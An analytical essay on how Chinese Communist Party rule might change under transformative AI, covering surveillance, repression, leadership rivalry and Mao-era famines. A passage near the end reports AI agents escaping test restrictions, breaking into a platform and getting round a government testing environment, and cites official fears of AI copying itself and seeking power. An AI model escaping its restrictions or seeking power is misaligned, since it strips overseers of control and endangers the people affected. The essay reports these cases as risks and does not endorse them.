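The Chongqing police cannot arrest Shen in Taipei, but in January 2026 a Chinese state-controlled media channel publicised satellite images marking his home and workplace, according to Lokmat Times' *Taiwan accuses China of transnational repression after state media targets DPP lawmaker* (2026). In October 2026, when Shen was running for mayor of Taipei, prosecutors there charged four people with illegally collecting data about him. They say two Hong Kong residents paid a private detective to watch Shen and his family for 39 days in the autumn of 2024. Infobae's *Taiwán emite órdenes de busca y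 captura contra dos hongkoneses* (2026) reports that the detective lacked staff and passed the job to another agency for half the money. That agency hid a small camera under the seat of a motorcycle outside Shen's home. Prosecutors want the detective to serve 18 months in prison, according to Focus Taiwan's *18-month jail sentence sought over surveillance of DPP's Shen* (2026).

The prosecutors call this transnational repression, but the two Hong Kongers have fled and no court has tested whether Beijing sent them. Taiwan's security service is also investigating whether Beijing paid for an attack on a comedian who had mocked Xi, according to UA.News' *Taiwan probes criminal links to Beijing's pressure*.

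Watching Shen cost roughly $300 a day and required two detective agencies, one of which was short-staffed. AI that could find a car in traffic footage or summarise weeks of video would make it affordable to watch thousands of people like him, even in a country that China does not control.

If China controlled Taiwan, the Party would want to change what people there believe. In August 2022 Lu Shaye, then China's ambassador to France, said on French television that after unification "we will do re-education". He was complaining that Taiwan's government had taught people to reject China, so he may have meant schoolbooks, not camps. But a white paper Beijing published the same month left out China's earlier promise not to send troops or officials to the island after unification. It still promised to respect Taiwan's way of life and private property if China's sovereignty and security were guaranteed.

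The Party would find it much harder to recruit enforcers in Taiwan than in Hong Kong, the obvious precedent, because Taiwan has three times as many people, has its own army and is used to choosing its own leaders.

### Three forecasts

*What Does China Want?* (2025), by David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan, draws on about 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches to argue that China's aims are limited and that its leadership cares mostly about borders, sovereignty, trade and staying in power. Kang's earlier book, *East Asia Before the West* (2010), describes a past China-centred order in which Korea and Vietnam sent tribute missions and accepted a lower rank, but their own kings governed them. Kang counts only two major wars among China, Korea, Japan and Vietnam between 1368 and 1841.

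This forecast fits the small number of wars China has fought since 1979, and it explains why most Chinese coercion concerns territory that Beijing regards as its own. Its weakness is that it relies on official texts, and a government that planned to replace the United States would also deny it. The tributary order could also be harsh about offensive language. In the 1390s the first Ming emperor found insults in letters from the Korean court and demanded that Korea hand over the minister he blamed. The king made excuses and kept his minister, but several Koreans whom the emperor was holding never came home.

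In *A World Safe for Autocracy?* (2019), the American political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argues that the Party wants to protect its own rule, not convert other countries, and that this makes life easier for other autocrats. The four initiatives and the surveillance exports fit her account well, as does the pressure on Australia, which was largely about the Party's reputation and had little to do with territory. Her article is a weaker guide to the future because it describes a China that had to live with democracies stronger than itself.

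Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in Joe Biden's White House, argues in *The Long Game* (2021) that the Party has pursued a strategy since 1989 to displace the American-led order, first in Asia and then globally. He bases this on Party documents and the changes in behaviour that followed them. He expects that by 2049 China would want to dominate its region, hold partial sway over much of the developing world, and promote autocratic norms over liberal ones.

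Matthew Kroenig of the Atlantic Council reaches a bleaker conclusion in a 2026 essay for Foreign Policy, which considers what would happen if the Party met its own goals, including a "world-class" military by 2049. The Atlantic Council's *Kroenig published in Foreign Policy on What Happens if China Succeeds* (2026) describes the result as a world that is "more dangerous, impoverished, and tyrannical". Kroenig infers how China would treat distant countries from how it treats Taiwan and the Philippines, but China has territorial disputes with both and none with Brazil. Doshi's narrower claim is easier to defend. China plainly wants more influence over the world's institutions, and it can get this without governing other countries.

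I think Weiss's forecast best fits China's conduct so far, though Doshi may be right about where that conduct leads as China gets stronger.

### A critic with no tie to China

Suppose a Brazilian journalist publishes a series on the camps in Xinjiang. If Kang and his co-authors are right, Beijing might complain to her government, since Xinjiang is one of its core concerns, but Brazil would deal with her as it liked. On Weiss's account, Beijing would care mainly about whether people in China could read her work. Until recently, an article in Portuguese was unlikely to reach them. AI translation removes that barrier, so the Party would have more reason to worry about her, or to make sure that Chinese AI systems never mention her. She would fare worse under Doshi's forecast, in which China would also want its leadership to look legitimate in Brazil, and Brazilian companies and ministries that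 depended on China would have a reason to stop employing her or giving her interviews.

None of these forecasts implies that Chinese police would arrest her. As long as China has rivals, her government could refuse China's requests and buy technology elsewhere. Australia similarly found other customers. Her newspaper might still drop her, as Marriott fired its hotel worker.

If the CCP gained a decisive strategic advantage, most of this protection would disappear. Every government would be in Thailand's position in 2025, with no stronger ally to turn to, and many would silence critics before Beijing asked. Critics could not escape by fleeing to another country, because they would face the same risk there.

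Transformative AI would also test Kang's model. The Ming and Qing empires were far stronger than Korea but let it govern itself, which suggests that a dominant China need not rule everyone it could conquer. But they held back partly because of cost. The Ming annexed Vietnam in 1407 and gave it up twenty years later, when a rebellion made it too expensive to hold, though the Qing conquered Xinjiang and kept it. If machines did the policing, occupying a foreign country might cost China very little, and the Party would have less reason to leave it alone.

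The CCP would probably still find it easier to get other countries to defer to it than to occupy them. Brazil could keep its elections, football and churches, and most Brazilians might notice little change. But a journalist would notice, and so would a voter who wanted a government that could say no to Beijing.

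## Whether unchallengeable power would relax or tighten control

A decisive strategic advantage would leave the Party with no strong enemy abroad, and AI policing might end the danger of revolt at home. Oscar Delaney argued in his 2025 essay that the Party could then become gentler, because rulers need to be harsh only if they fear losing power. If superintelligence made the government impossible to overthrow, and everyone knew this, leaders would have less to fear from a speech or a march. Miniature drones could incapacitate anyone who attempted serious violence, so the police would have less reason to stop people from talking about it. Violent rebellion might become almost the only political act the state still punished.

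Delaney holds this view loosely, and expects only somewhat more personal freedom than people in China have today. He also doubts that speech which cannot change anything is worth much to the speaker. His argument depends on four claims:

- The Party represses people mainly because it fears that they will overthrow it.
- AI would make overthrow impossible.
- The leaders would believe this, and so would everyone else.
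- The leaders would have no other strong reason to restrict speech and protest.

The claim that AI could make a popular revolt hopeless is the easiest to accept, because machine police would not refuse orders. But the same machines would make repression easier. A ruler who cares only about keeping power will allow a protest if the chance that it brings him down, multiplied by what he would lose, is smaller than the burden of stopping it.

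Suppose a protest has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending a ruler's hold on power, which he values at 100,000 units. His expected loss is 10 units, so if stopping the protest takes effort worth 20 units, he lets it go ahead. AI might cut the chance to 1 in 10 million, which reduces the expected loss to 0.01 units. He would still allow the protest if stopping it took 1 unit of effort, but he would stop it if that took only 0.005 units, even though he is far safer than before. Delaney is right about a ruler who faces no risk, but a ruler who faces a tiny risk has no reason to relax if he can remove it with almost no effort.

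### Richer and stricter

If strength made the Party more tolerant, repression should have fallen as China grew. The table compares World Bank figures for China's income per head, in current dollars, with Freedom House's assessments. Freedom House rates political rights and civil liberties from 1 (best) to 7 (worst) and gives each country an overall score out of 100, shown here from 2014.

| Year | Income per head | Political rights | Civil liberties | Overall score |
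|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | $320 | 7 | 7 | – |
| 2000 | $960 | 7 | 6 | – |
| 2010 | $4,550 | 7 | 6 | – |
| 2014 | $7,600 | 7 | 6 | 17 |
| 2020 | $10,400 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| 2024 | $13,300 | 7 | 6 | 9 |

Freedom House's civil liberties rating for China improved by one point in the late 1990s, and neither that rating nor its political rights rating has changed since. Its overall score, which is more sensitive, fell by almost half between 2014 and 2020, while income rose by more than a third. Freedom House has relied heavily on American government money, and its scores are judgments that miss some real gains. Until 2003, for example, a Chinese couple needed a letter from an employer or neighbourhood committee to marry. People in China now have far more control over their private lives than they did in 1990, but they have gained very little political freedom and have lost some since Xi took power.

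The party's control was looser in the 2000s. In 2003 police in Guangzhou detained Sun Zhigang, a young designer, for not carrying the right residence papers, and he died after a beating in custody. A local newspaper exposed the case, legal scholars petitioned the legislature, and within months the government abolished the system under which he had been detained. Lawyers began to specialise in suing officials. There were still limits, and in 2009 a court sentenced Liu Xiaobo to 11 years for helping to write a manifesto for democracy. But under Xi control tightened quickly. In July 2015 police began rounding up about 300 lawyers and activists, many of whom did the kind of work that had helped to change the law in 2003.

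By most outside measures the Party was stronger in 2015 than in 2003, but its leaders did not seem to feel stronger. They had watched the Arab uprisings of 2011, and in 2012 a scandal brought down Bo Xilai, a Politburo member who had sought a place in the top leadership. Late that year Xi reportedly told officials that when the Soviet party fell, nobody had been man enough to resist. The Party may well repress people out of fear, as Delaney assumes, but its fear does not reliably shrink as its power grows.

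Also, the Party probably tolerated some criticism in the 2000s because it had not yet learned how to control it, rather than out of confidence. The internet was new, local governments had more money of their own, and the top leadership was more divided. AI would give the Party the means to control criticism.

### Ruling by spin

Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman give a different reason to expect less violence. In *Spin Dictators* (2022) they argue that most autocrats now manipulate what people know instead of terrorising them. Such a ruler holds elections he will win, lets a few small newspapers criticise him, and convinces most of the public that he is competent. By their count, the share of dictators who ruled by fear fell from about 60% of those who took power in the 1970s to under 10% of those who took power in the 2000s, while the share who ruled by spin rose from 13% to 53%.

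They think economic development caused the change. Rich economies need educated people to be creative, which is hard to achieve through fear, and foreign customers and investors may object to visible brutality. China fits this explanation awkwardly because its population is increasingly educated and it trades with the whole world, yet they class Xi among those who still rule by fear, with better technology.

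Transformative AI would weaken both pressures, since the Party would need neither educated workers nor foreign customers. It would also make spin easier, because an AI system could give each person a different and convincing reason to be content. The Party might then arrest fewer people without allowing more opposition. Most people would find this government gentler, but it would lack the tolerance Delaney describes, in which people could hear dissidents but couldn't overthrow the government.

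### How totalitarian regimes have ended

In his 2008 essay *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan examined the most extreme dictatorships, which try to control nearly every part of life. He observed that ordinary people had almost never overthrown one. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet Union and China became less totalitarian after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors were less committed to the ideology and chose to loosen control. Caplan therefore thought such regimes were weakest at succession. Their other weakness, in his view, was the existence of freer and richer countries, which made officials doubt their own system.

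Caplan then asked which technologies might remove these weaknesses. Better surveillance would help rulers find doubters, and genetic screening or drugs might make people more obedient. Longer lives for rulers would postpone succession. A world government would leave no outside society for people to compare with their own. He guessed that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government arising within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. He presented this as a rough judgment, without data to support it.

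AI could do some of what Caplan expected from genes and drugs. Software that read officials' messages could detect private doubts like those Khrushchev and Deng hid to survive. With wealth from AI, free countries would no longer look so much richer. AI research might even lengthen lives, which evidently interests Xi. In a conversation broadcast live in September 2025, he told Vladimir Putin that, by some predictions, people might live to 150 this century.

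Caplan's history counts against the argument that secure rulers soften. In their last years, Stalin and Mao were about as secure as dictators get, and neither relaxed control. Their successors did, and some of those successors had suffered under the old ruler. If AI made the ruler safer and helped him choose a like-minded heir, it would remove the kind of succession that used to bring relaxation.

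### Motives other than fear of revolt

Victor Shih, a political scientist at UC San Diego who studies the Chinese elite, told Patel in *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics* (2025) that the Party's instinct is to preserve its power as well as its survival. In his account, leaders may reject a policy that would improve public health if it would make scientists more independent, even when they expect to survive politically either way. If Shih is right, the Party would have reasons to restrict an independent newspaper even when the newspaper could no longer harm it.

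Doctrine is another motive for control. Officials who want to forge one national identity, or to guide how people use their leisure, want to change what people think, and they would not stop merely because those people were powerless. Uyghur parents who teach their children to pray would be no threat to a state with a superintelligent police force, but they would still be an obstacle to assimilation.

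The security services also have careers and budgets to protect. China's public security budget overtook its defence budget around 2010, though no revolt was in sight. The Party's special office for Falun Gong lasted until 2018, nearly two decades after the ban, and a reorganisation then moved its work into other agencies. Hong Kong's police kept making national security arrests after the opposition had gone, though of less prominent people. Officers need not be cynical for this to happen, because people whose job is to look for threats will find some, and reporting that their department is no longer necessary rarely earns them promotion.

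Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) summarises an April article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, in Qiushi, the Party's main theory journal. Chen lists six kinds of threat: foreign-backed subversion, coercion by hegemonic powers, separatism, terrorism, espionage and the technology contest between great powers. These would remain even if nobody in China ever protested again. He wants national security work to move from reacting to threats towards early warning and "proactive shaping". As long as China had rivals, a minister could describe a critic as their tool. Only a decisive strategic advantage could remove that argument, and it might not, since officials could still blame exiles.

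### Rivals at the top

China's leaders also fear one another. In October 2025 the defence ministry announced that the Party had expelled nine senior officers. They included He Weidong, one of the two generals ranked directly below Xi on the military commission, and Miao Hua, who had overseen officers' promotions and political loyalty. In January 2026 the ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. Zhang's father had fought alongside Xi's, and Xi had kept Zhang on well past the usual retirement age.

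The authorities cited corruption, which is common in the Chinese military and may well be part of the explanation. But the army's newspaper also accused Zhang and Liu of trampling on the system that gives Xi, as chairman, the final say. Xi had promoted most of these men himself, yet he did not trust them, even though no mass protests were threatening him.

Rivalry at the top matters to ordinary people because factions can use public anger. In April 1976, when crowds in Tiananmen Square mourned the late premier Zhou Enlai, Deng Xiaoping's enemies blamed him and had him dismissed. In late 1978, Deng tolerated political posters on a wall in Beijing while they attacked his rivals. Then an electrician named Wei Jingsheng put up a poster warning that Deng might become a dictator. Police arrested Wei in March 1979, and a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The 1989 demonstrations split the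 leadership and ended Zhao Ziyang's career. A leader who remembers this history could think a popular revolt impossible and still worry that a colleague would pose as the protesters' ally.

### Would AI free one leader from his colleagues?

Xi has already gone a long way towards ruling alone. Shih says that Xi moved decisions out of the Politburo Standing Committee, whose members were formally equal, and into "leading groups" that he chairs and where nearly everyone else ranks below him. Nobody in those meetings would argue with him. This arrangement gives Xi a huge workload, because he has to choose between policy options in many fields, using briefings that other people write.

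AI could write the leader's briefings, check whether provinces had carried out his orders, and warn him about disloyal generals. It could replace much of the winning coalition that keeps him in power. The Party's discipline bodies already use AI to look for corruption. Cowhig, introducing a translated overview of this work, says that automated auditing can favour centralisation, but that the result depends on who controls the data and who defines abnormal behaviour.

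Somebody would have to run these systems for Xi, who cannot check the code himself. One candidate is Ding Xuexiang, the Standing Committee member responsible for science and technology. Shih says Ding also runs the office of the Party's cybersecurity commission and used to manage the flow of information to and from Xi's desk. A leader who depended on AI would need fewer generals but would have to trust someone like Ding much more.

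If AI did make Xi feel safe from his colleagues, public criticism would be less dangerous to him, which favours Delaney's forecast. But what he did then would depend heavily on what he wanted. Radicals persecuted his father, a senior official, and sent the young Xi to live in a poor village for seven years, yet he kept applying to join the Party until it accepted him. A professor who had known him since their youth told American diplomats in 2009 that Xi was pragmatic and did not care about money, but that power might corrupt him. None of this is strong evidence of what he would do if he felt completely secure. His 14 years in office are better evidence, because he allowed people less freedom as his control over the Party grew.

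Xi is 73 and has no obvious heir. Any dictator who names a successor creates a rival, and Mao's first two chosen heirs both died before him, one in detention and the other in a plane crash while fleeing the country. Ding is the youngest member of the Standing Committee, but he was born in 1962 and has never run a province. A successor without Xi's authority might loosen control to win friends, as Khrushchev did, or tighten it to look strong. If Xi died before AI had made the top post secure, the pattern Caplan described could still apply, and this may be the most likely route to a softer Party.

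### The fear of losing control of AI

AI might free the Party from its fear of the public, but it has also recently given its leaders something new to fear. After the Politburo studied AI in April 2025, Helen Toner of Georgetown University observed in DigiChina's *Forum* that the official account did not mention AGI or superintelligence.

By then, Chinese regulators had begun to write about losing control of AI. A safety framework that the internet regulator backed in September 2024 said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power, according to NDTV. The 2025 version added that AI might make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". An official commentary on Qiushi's website, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), argued that machines can help people compare options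 but cannot judge for them what is fair.

In the same week, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong Yan (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, another article on Qiushi's website, used the break-in to argue that loss of control is a real risk, and blamed American policy for paying too little attention to safety. But NDTV reports that a Chinese model, Kimi K3, also got round a British government testing environment in August.

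In November, Fang Binxing, the engineer best known for designing the Great Firewall, proposed four limits on AI systems. According to Guangming Online (2026), he would let AI make its own plans, improve itself, and use resources and software tools, but not rewrite its final goals, approve its own evolution, expand in a self-sustaining loop or widen its own permissions. He thinks AI can be dangerous without being conscious, because a system that puts its task above its constraints will treat human intervention as an obstacle. The limits are sensible, but Fang did not explain how anyone would enforce them on a system smarter than its supervisors.

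Fan Yaolin, who works at a research centre under the industry ministry, is more sceptical about enforcement. In *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* (Guangming Daily, 2026), Fan argues that rules added around a finished model can fail because an attacker needs to find only one gap. Andrew Yao, a senior computer scientist, goes further. He has warned of existential risks and said that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, has a reason to highlight such remarks.

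In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's intelligence chief, published the fullest official account so far of how AI could endanger the country. According to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), he wrote that adversaries could use AI to "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security". He described bots that spread rumours, deepfakes that divide society, and foreign spies who use AI to collect secrets. In Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said Beijing fears, for example, a fake video of Xi announcing something he never announced.

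Chen's answer is more Party control over AI. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) gives foreign readers a milder account, in which he wants a system to manage risks so that the technology can develop healthily. Halter (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, concludes that the Party worries mainly about what AI could do to its hold on politics. That fits Chen's essay, but Chen runs the spy agency and would be expected to emphasise enemies. The Chinese system also includes the regulators and scientists who worry about runaway AI.

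Shih thinks the two fears are connected. He says the leaders are afraid that someone outside the Party, or even inside it, will use AI to usurp its power, so they want a way to stop everything. Ding said at Davos in 2025 that China should not go all out on AI without knowing what the brakes are. On this reasoning, the Party would want its own officials inside the leading AI laboratories, with the authority to halt a project. It already has the means, since Chinese company law requires firms to make room for Party organisations.

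Despite this, Chinese developers are trying to catch up with American ones on AI that improves itself, according to the South China Morning Post's *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (2026). If they succeed, the Party will have to decide how much of this technology ordinary people may use.

The fear of AI undermines the claim that overthrow would become impossible. Even if protests no longer mattered, an engineer with access to a powerful model might be a greater threat than any crowd in Chinese history. The Party could respond narrowly, by guarding chips, laboratories and a few thousand engineers, and leave everyone else alone. Other governments may have to do much the same. It could instead treat anyone with a capable AI assistant as a potential saboteur, and use this to justify reading everyone's conversations with AI. Chen's essay points towards the broader response, because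 he treats rumours and cyberattacks as parts of one security problem.

### What to watch for

Fewer arrests would be a poor sign of relaxation, because the police make fewer arrests when they can warn people before they act. More complaints online would not be much better evidence, because censors have long tolerated some grumbling and many of the posts might come from bots.

The best sign of softening would be the Party letting organisations it does not control survive and grow, such as an unregistered church with a thousand members or a union that chose its own leaders. Repealing the offence of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", as a few Chinese lawyers and political advisers have publicly urged, would also be strong evidence, because the authorities would be giving up a convenient tool. Freeing Ilham Tohti would be strong evidence too, because a secure government would have little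 reason to keep him in prison. Security spending would also have to fall, or at least stop rising, while the technology improved.

If control tightened, the first signs would probably be small. The police might start punishing people for what they said privately to an AI assistant, or the government might use those conversations to enforce the rules on what parents teach their children. The security ministry might take over AI regulation from the agencies that also have to promote the industry. If the Party found new kinds of enemies soon after declaring victory over the old ones, its fear would have little to do with the danger it actually faced.

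The Party congress due in 2027 will be one of the first tests. If Xi named a younger heir and gave him real authority over the army, that would suggest he feels safe among his colleagues. If he instead took another term, promoted nobody who could replace him and kept removing generals, he would be acting as if he were in danger, despite having almost no open opponents.

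## Mao-era catastrophes and the risk of another ideological disaster

When colleagues fear a ruler, they tell him less about what is going wrong. Between 1959 and 1961, Mao's Great Leap Forward caused a famine that killed at least 16.5 million people and perhaps as many as 45 million, more than any other famine in history. A forecast of life under the Party therefore needs to estimate the small probability of a very large disaster as well as describe ordinary years.

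### How the Great Leap became a famine

In November 1957 Mao declared in Moscow that China would overtake Britain within 15 years. Premier Zhou Enlai and chief economic planner Chen Yun had argued for a slower pace. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how Mao attacked both men at Party conferences in early 1958 until they confessed to being too conservative. Some cautious provincial leaders lost their posts.

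In 1958 the Party believed that communes would bring communism within reach. About 41 million people, a fifth of the farm workforce, left farming, many of them to make iron and steel. Local officials then competed to report miraculous harvests. In September officials in Guangdong claimed 60,437 jin of rice per mu, or about 450 tonnes per hectare, while a very good modern field yields about ten. All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues give figures exaggerated their 1958 grain output, from 13% in Jilin to 308% in Shandong. Mao worried about what to do with the supposed surplus and proposed planting less. The area under grain fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959, as yields also fell.

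The state had banned private grain markets, and each autumn it took grain from the communes to feed the cities, to export and to store. In 1959 the harvest per person fell by about 15%, but the state took roughly 10% more grain than the year before and exported a record 4.16 million tonnes. The communal kitchens where villagers ate ran out of food that winter, and the government stopped villagers from leaving to look for more.

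Party leaders had a chance to change course when they met at Lushan in July 1959. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote Mao a private letter criticising the exaggeration and waste of the Great Leap Forward. Mao circulated the letter, accused Peng of leading an anti-Party clique and replaced him. The Party then punished more than three million people as "right opportunists". The leaders had been lowering some targets before Lushan, but afterwards they renewed the Leap. That autumn, officials who admitted to a poor harvest risked their careers.

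### Why the best farmland starved

The countryside as a whole had enough food. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) covers 19 provinces with 77% of China's population. After the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, rural people still had an average of about 2,300 calories a day, nearly three times what the economists thought was needed to prevent mass starvation. But in the famine years, unlike other years, provinces that grew more grain per person tended to have higher death rates.

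They argue that the state took a fixed amount from each place, based on what it expected the place to grow. Checking a harvest often took more than a year, so these expectations came from harvests at least two years old. Meng and colleagues illustrate the effect with invented numbers. Region A normally grows 250 tonnes and region B grows 170, and each needs 100 to survive. The state takes 106 tonnes from A and 29 from B to feed a city of similar size. If both harvests fall by a fifth, A grows 200 tonnes and keeps 94, so some people starve. B grows 136 and keeps 107, which is enough. The city still gets about 135 tonnes, more than it needs.

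To test this, they estimated the gap between the expected and actual harvest in each province from 1954 to 1964. Death rates rose with the gap, and their model predicts that rates would have stayed near normal without one. By their rough calculation, inflexible quotas explain between 32% and 43% of the famine deaths. Other causes, including the zeal of local officials, could account for the rest.

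The fixed quotas protected Beijing from being cheated by local officials, who hid grain when they wanted to keep it and exaggerated harvests when they wanted promotion. But the quotas also meant that an honest report of a bad harvest did not reduce the amount of grain owed.

### What Beijing knew

Fan and colleagues argue that provincial officials knew how bad the famine was but the central government did not. They compare how much grain Beijing required each province to send away with how much provincial officials sold back to hungry villages. By 1959, officials were selling back more in the provinces where the famine was worse. Beijing did not systematically favour those provinces until 1961, by which time more than 15 million people had died by the paper's estimate.

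The same pattern would appear if Mao had known about the famine but cared more about other things. Dikötter's *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* says that Mao received many reports of the horror and still pushed for more grain. It quotes him telling a secret meeting in March 1959 that it would be better for half the people to die so that the rest could eat their fill, though other historians read the remark as a metaphor for cancelling industrial projects. Zhou's *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence* (2016) also concludes from Chinese archives that the Leap's failure was soon evident and that the authorities deliberately ignored it. It is hard to say how much Mao knew about the number of deaths, but a senior colleague had warned him by July 1959, and Mao punished him.

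Estimates of the famine's death toll differ because many deaths went unregistered and because demographers have to guess how many people would have died anyway. Meng and colleagues cite 16.5 million from Ansley Coale, 30 million from Judith Banister and 45 million from Dikötter. Coale relied heavily on official death rates, Banister corrected more for missing deaths, and Dikötter used Party archives and assumed a low normal death rate. China had about 650 million people, so lowering the assumed normal rate by one death per thousand adds about 2 million deaths to a three-year estimate.

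### Ambition among the officials

*The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) examines whether some provincial leaders took too much grain to win promotion. Kung and Chen compared full members of the Central Committee with alternate members, who ranked just below them and had more to gain from impressing Mao. They found that provinces run by alternate members had an excess procurement ratio about 3% higher, and they attributed 16.83% of the excess death rate to political rank.

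These numbers are not safe to use. In a 2023 notice about *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, the editors of the American Political Science Review warned that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are unavailable. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) used a different method, comparing leaders who ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate members. The difference in procurement near the line was three times the average difference between the two groups. This supports the original idea, but it comes from one of the same researchers. The public competition to report absurd harvests is better evidence that ambition mattered.

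### The Cultural Revolution

After the famine, Liu Shaoqi, Mao's second-in-command, told officials that much of the disaster was man-made, and he and Deng Xiaoping helped restore farming. In 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, calling on students and workers to attack officials who were supposedly leading China back to capitalism. Dikötter sees it as Mao's revenge on colleagues who had opposed him during the Leap. Liu died in custody in 1969 and Peng Dehuai in 1974, both after years of abuse.

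The sociologist Andrew Walder has made the most careful estimates of deaths in the Cultural Revolution, using histories published by Chinese counties. In 2003 he and Yang Su estimated that between 750,000 and 1.5 million people died in the countryside. In 2014 he put the toll for the whole country at 1.1 to 1.6 million by 1971, with 22 to 30 million people persecuted in some way. The authorities killed most of the victims while attacking supposed enemies and restoring order, and the student Red Guards killed far fewer. The Cultural Revolution ended only after Mao died in September 1976 and his colleagues arrested his widow and her allies within a month.

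### One child, and zero COVID

Later leaders made smaller mistakes but were also slow to correct them. Around 1980 Song Jian, a missile scientist, used computers to project China's population, which was then just under a billion. He calculated that it would pass 4 billion by 2080 if women went on having three children each. He recommended a population of 650 to 700 million in a century, and his work helped persuade the leadership to limit most couples to one child.

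The projections behind the one-child policy were calculated correctly but rested on a poor assumption about future births. Births per woman had already fallen from nearly six to under three during the 1970s and would probably have kept falling. The projections also ignored what the policy would do to rural couples, who relied on a son to support them in old age. In 1983 alone, officials sterilised about 20 million people.

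The government had evidence that a milder policy could work. From 1985 it let couples in Yicheng, a rural county in Shanxi, have two children if they married late and spaced the births, and the county's population grew more slowly than China's between the 1982 and 2000 censuses. China's birth rate fell below the replacement level in the early 1990s, but the one-child limit lasted until the end of 2015. Family planning had become a basic national policy, and a large bureaucracy depended on enforcing it.

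The one-child policy also worsened the shortage of women, because parents who could have only one child often preferred a boy. The Hoover Institution projected around 2018 that a fifth of Chinese men in their early forties would never have married by 2030, up from 4% in 2000. But birth rates have fallen just as far in South Korea and Taiwan without a one-child limit, so the policy probably caused much of the suffering but less of the population decline.

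Zero-COVID kept deaths in China very low in 2020 and 2021, while other countries lost millions of people. Then the Omicron variant made the virus much harder to contain, and in the spring of 2022 Shanghai's 25 million people spent about two months in lockdown. That May the Politburo Standing Committee told officials to fight any words or actions that questioned the policy. Days later a team led from Fudan University in Shanghai forecast in Nature Medicine that lifting the controls without better protection could kill about 1.55 million people in six months, and that vaccinating the elderly and using antiviral drugs would prevent most of those deaths.

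The government lifted most of the controls in December, at the start of winter, when only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster. Researchers in Seattle later estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in the first two months. China probably still had fewer deaths per person than the United States. But its leaders had seven months after the forecast to prepare, and they spent much of that time defending the old policy.

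### How the Party judged its own mistakes

In June 1981 the Central Committee adopted a resolution on the Party's history since 1949. It called the Cultural Revolution the worst setback since the founding of the People's Republic and held Mao chiefly responsible. It also called the decision against Peng Dehuai entirely wrong. It blamed the losses of 1959 to 1961 on the Great Leap Forward and the campaign against right opportunism, along with natural disasters and the Soviet Union's cancellation of contracts, but gave no death toll. It concluded that Mao's contributions came first and his errors second.

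The Party's 1981 resolution on its history is the best evidence that the Party can admit a terrible mistake. Thousands of senior officials discussed the draft, and the new leaders also changed the political system. Deng criticised the excessive concentration of power in one person, and the 1982 constitution limited the president to two terms. But the Party passed the resolution five years after Mao's death, and many of the new leaders had been his victims. The legislature abolished the term limit under Xi.

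In November 2021 the Party adopted another resolution on its history. It upheld the 1981 verdict and still described the Cultural Revolution as a disaster, but it dealt with Mao's mistakes briefly and gave about half its length to achievements under Xi. It described Xi's position as the Party's core as decisive for China's future. A young official who relied on this text would learn that Mao made mistakes, but little about how Mao's colleagues allowed them to happen.

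### Which causes remain

A famine like Mao's is now very unlikely. Farmers sell their own crops, most families have savings, and China imports more food than any other country. In 1959 the state was the only source of food if a harvest failed. Mass mobilisation is also much weaker, although the Covid lockdowns showed that the Party can still recruit millions of people to enforce a policy in their own neighbourhoods.

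The political causes of the Mao-era disasters have changed less. One leader dominates again, and people who criticise his policies risk their careers or their freedom. In *Meritocracy or Patronage*, Su and Tao (2024) argue that Chinese leaders since Mao have needed networks of loyal followers to survive political struggles, which conflicts with promoting the most competent officials. Officials chosen for loyalty are unlikely to criticise the leader's policies as Peng Dehuai did in his letter to Mao. There is still no opposition party to campaign on the government's failures.

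The economist Amartya Sen argued that famines do not happen in democracies with a free press, because elections and newspapers push governments to act in time. He contrasted China with India, which since independence has had no famine as large as China's Great Leap famine. But he and Jean Drèze also calculated that India's higher death rate in normal years caused more extra deaths every eight years than that famine did. A one-party state may be better than a democracy at routine tasks such as providing basic health care, but worse at stopping a disaster its leader caused.

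Transformative AI could bring back one economic cause of the Mao-era famine, which was dependence on a single supplier. People who lived on state payments would depend on the state much as villagers did when they ate in communal kitchens. Abundance would make a shortage unlikely, but if a mistake or a punishment cut off a region, people there would have little to fall back on.

### Would superintelligence have prevented the famine?

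Delaney thinks an economy run by superintelligence would probably avoid blunders like the Great Leap, because central planners could process information as well as a market does. He is right about a large part of the famine. Satellites and a simple crop model would have exposed Guangdong's rice claim at once. Planners could also have set quotas from the actual harvest, which by Meng and colleagues' estimate would have prevented about a third or more of the deaths.

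Better calculation would not have made Mao listen. The Fudan team made a good forecast in 2022, and the government did too little with it. Song Jian's case is in some ways more worrying, because the leaders did listen to his computer-based advice. If leaders asked a superintelligence how to reduce China's population to 700 million, it might give them an excellent plan for a goal that nobody should pursue.

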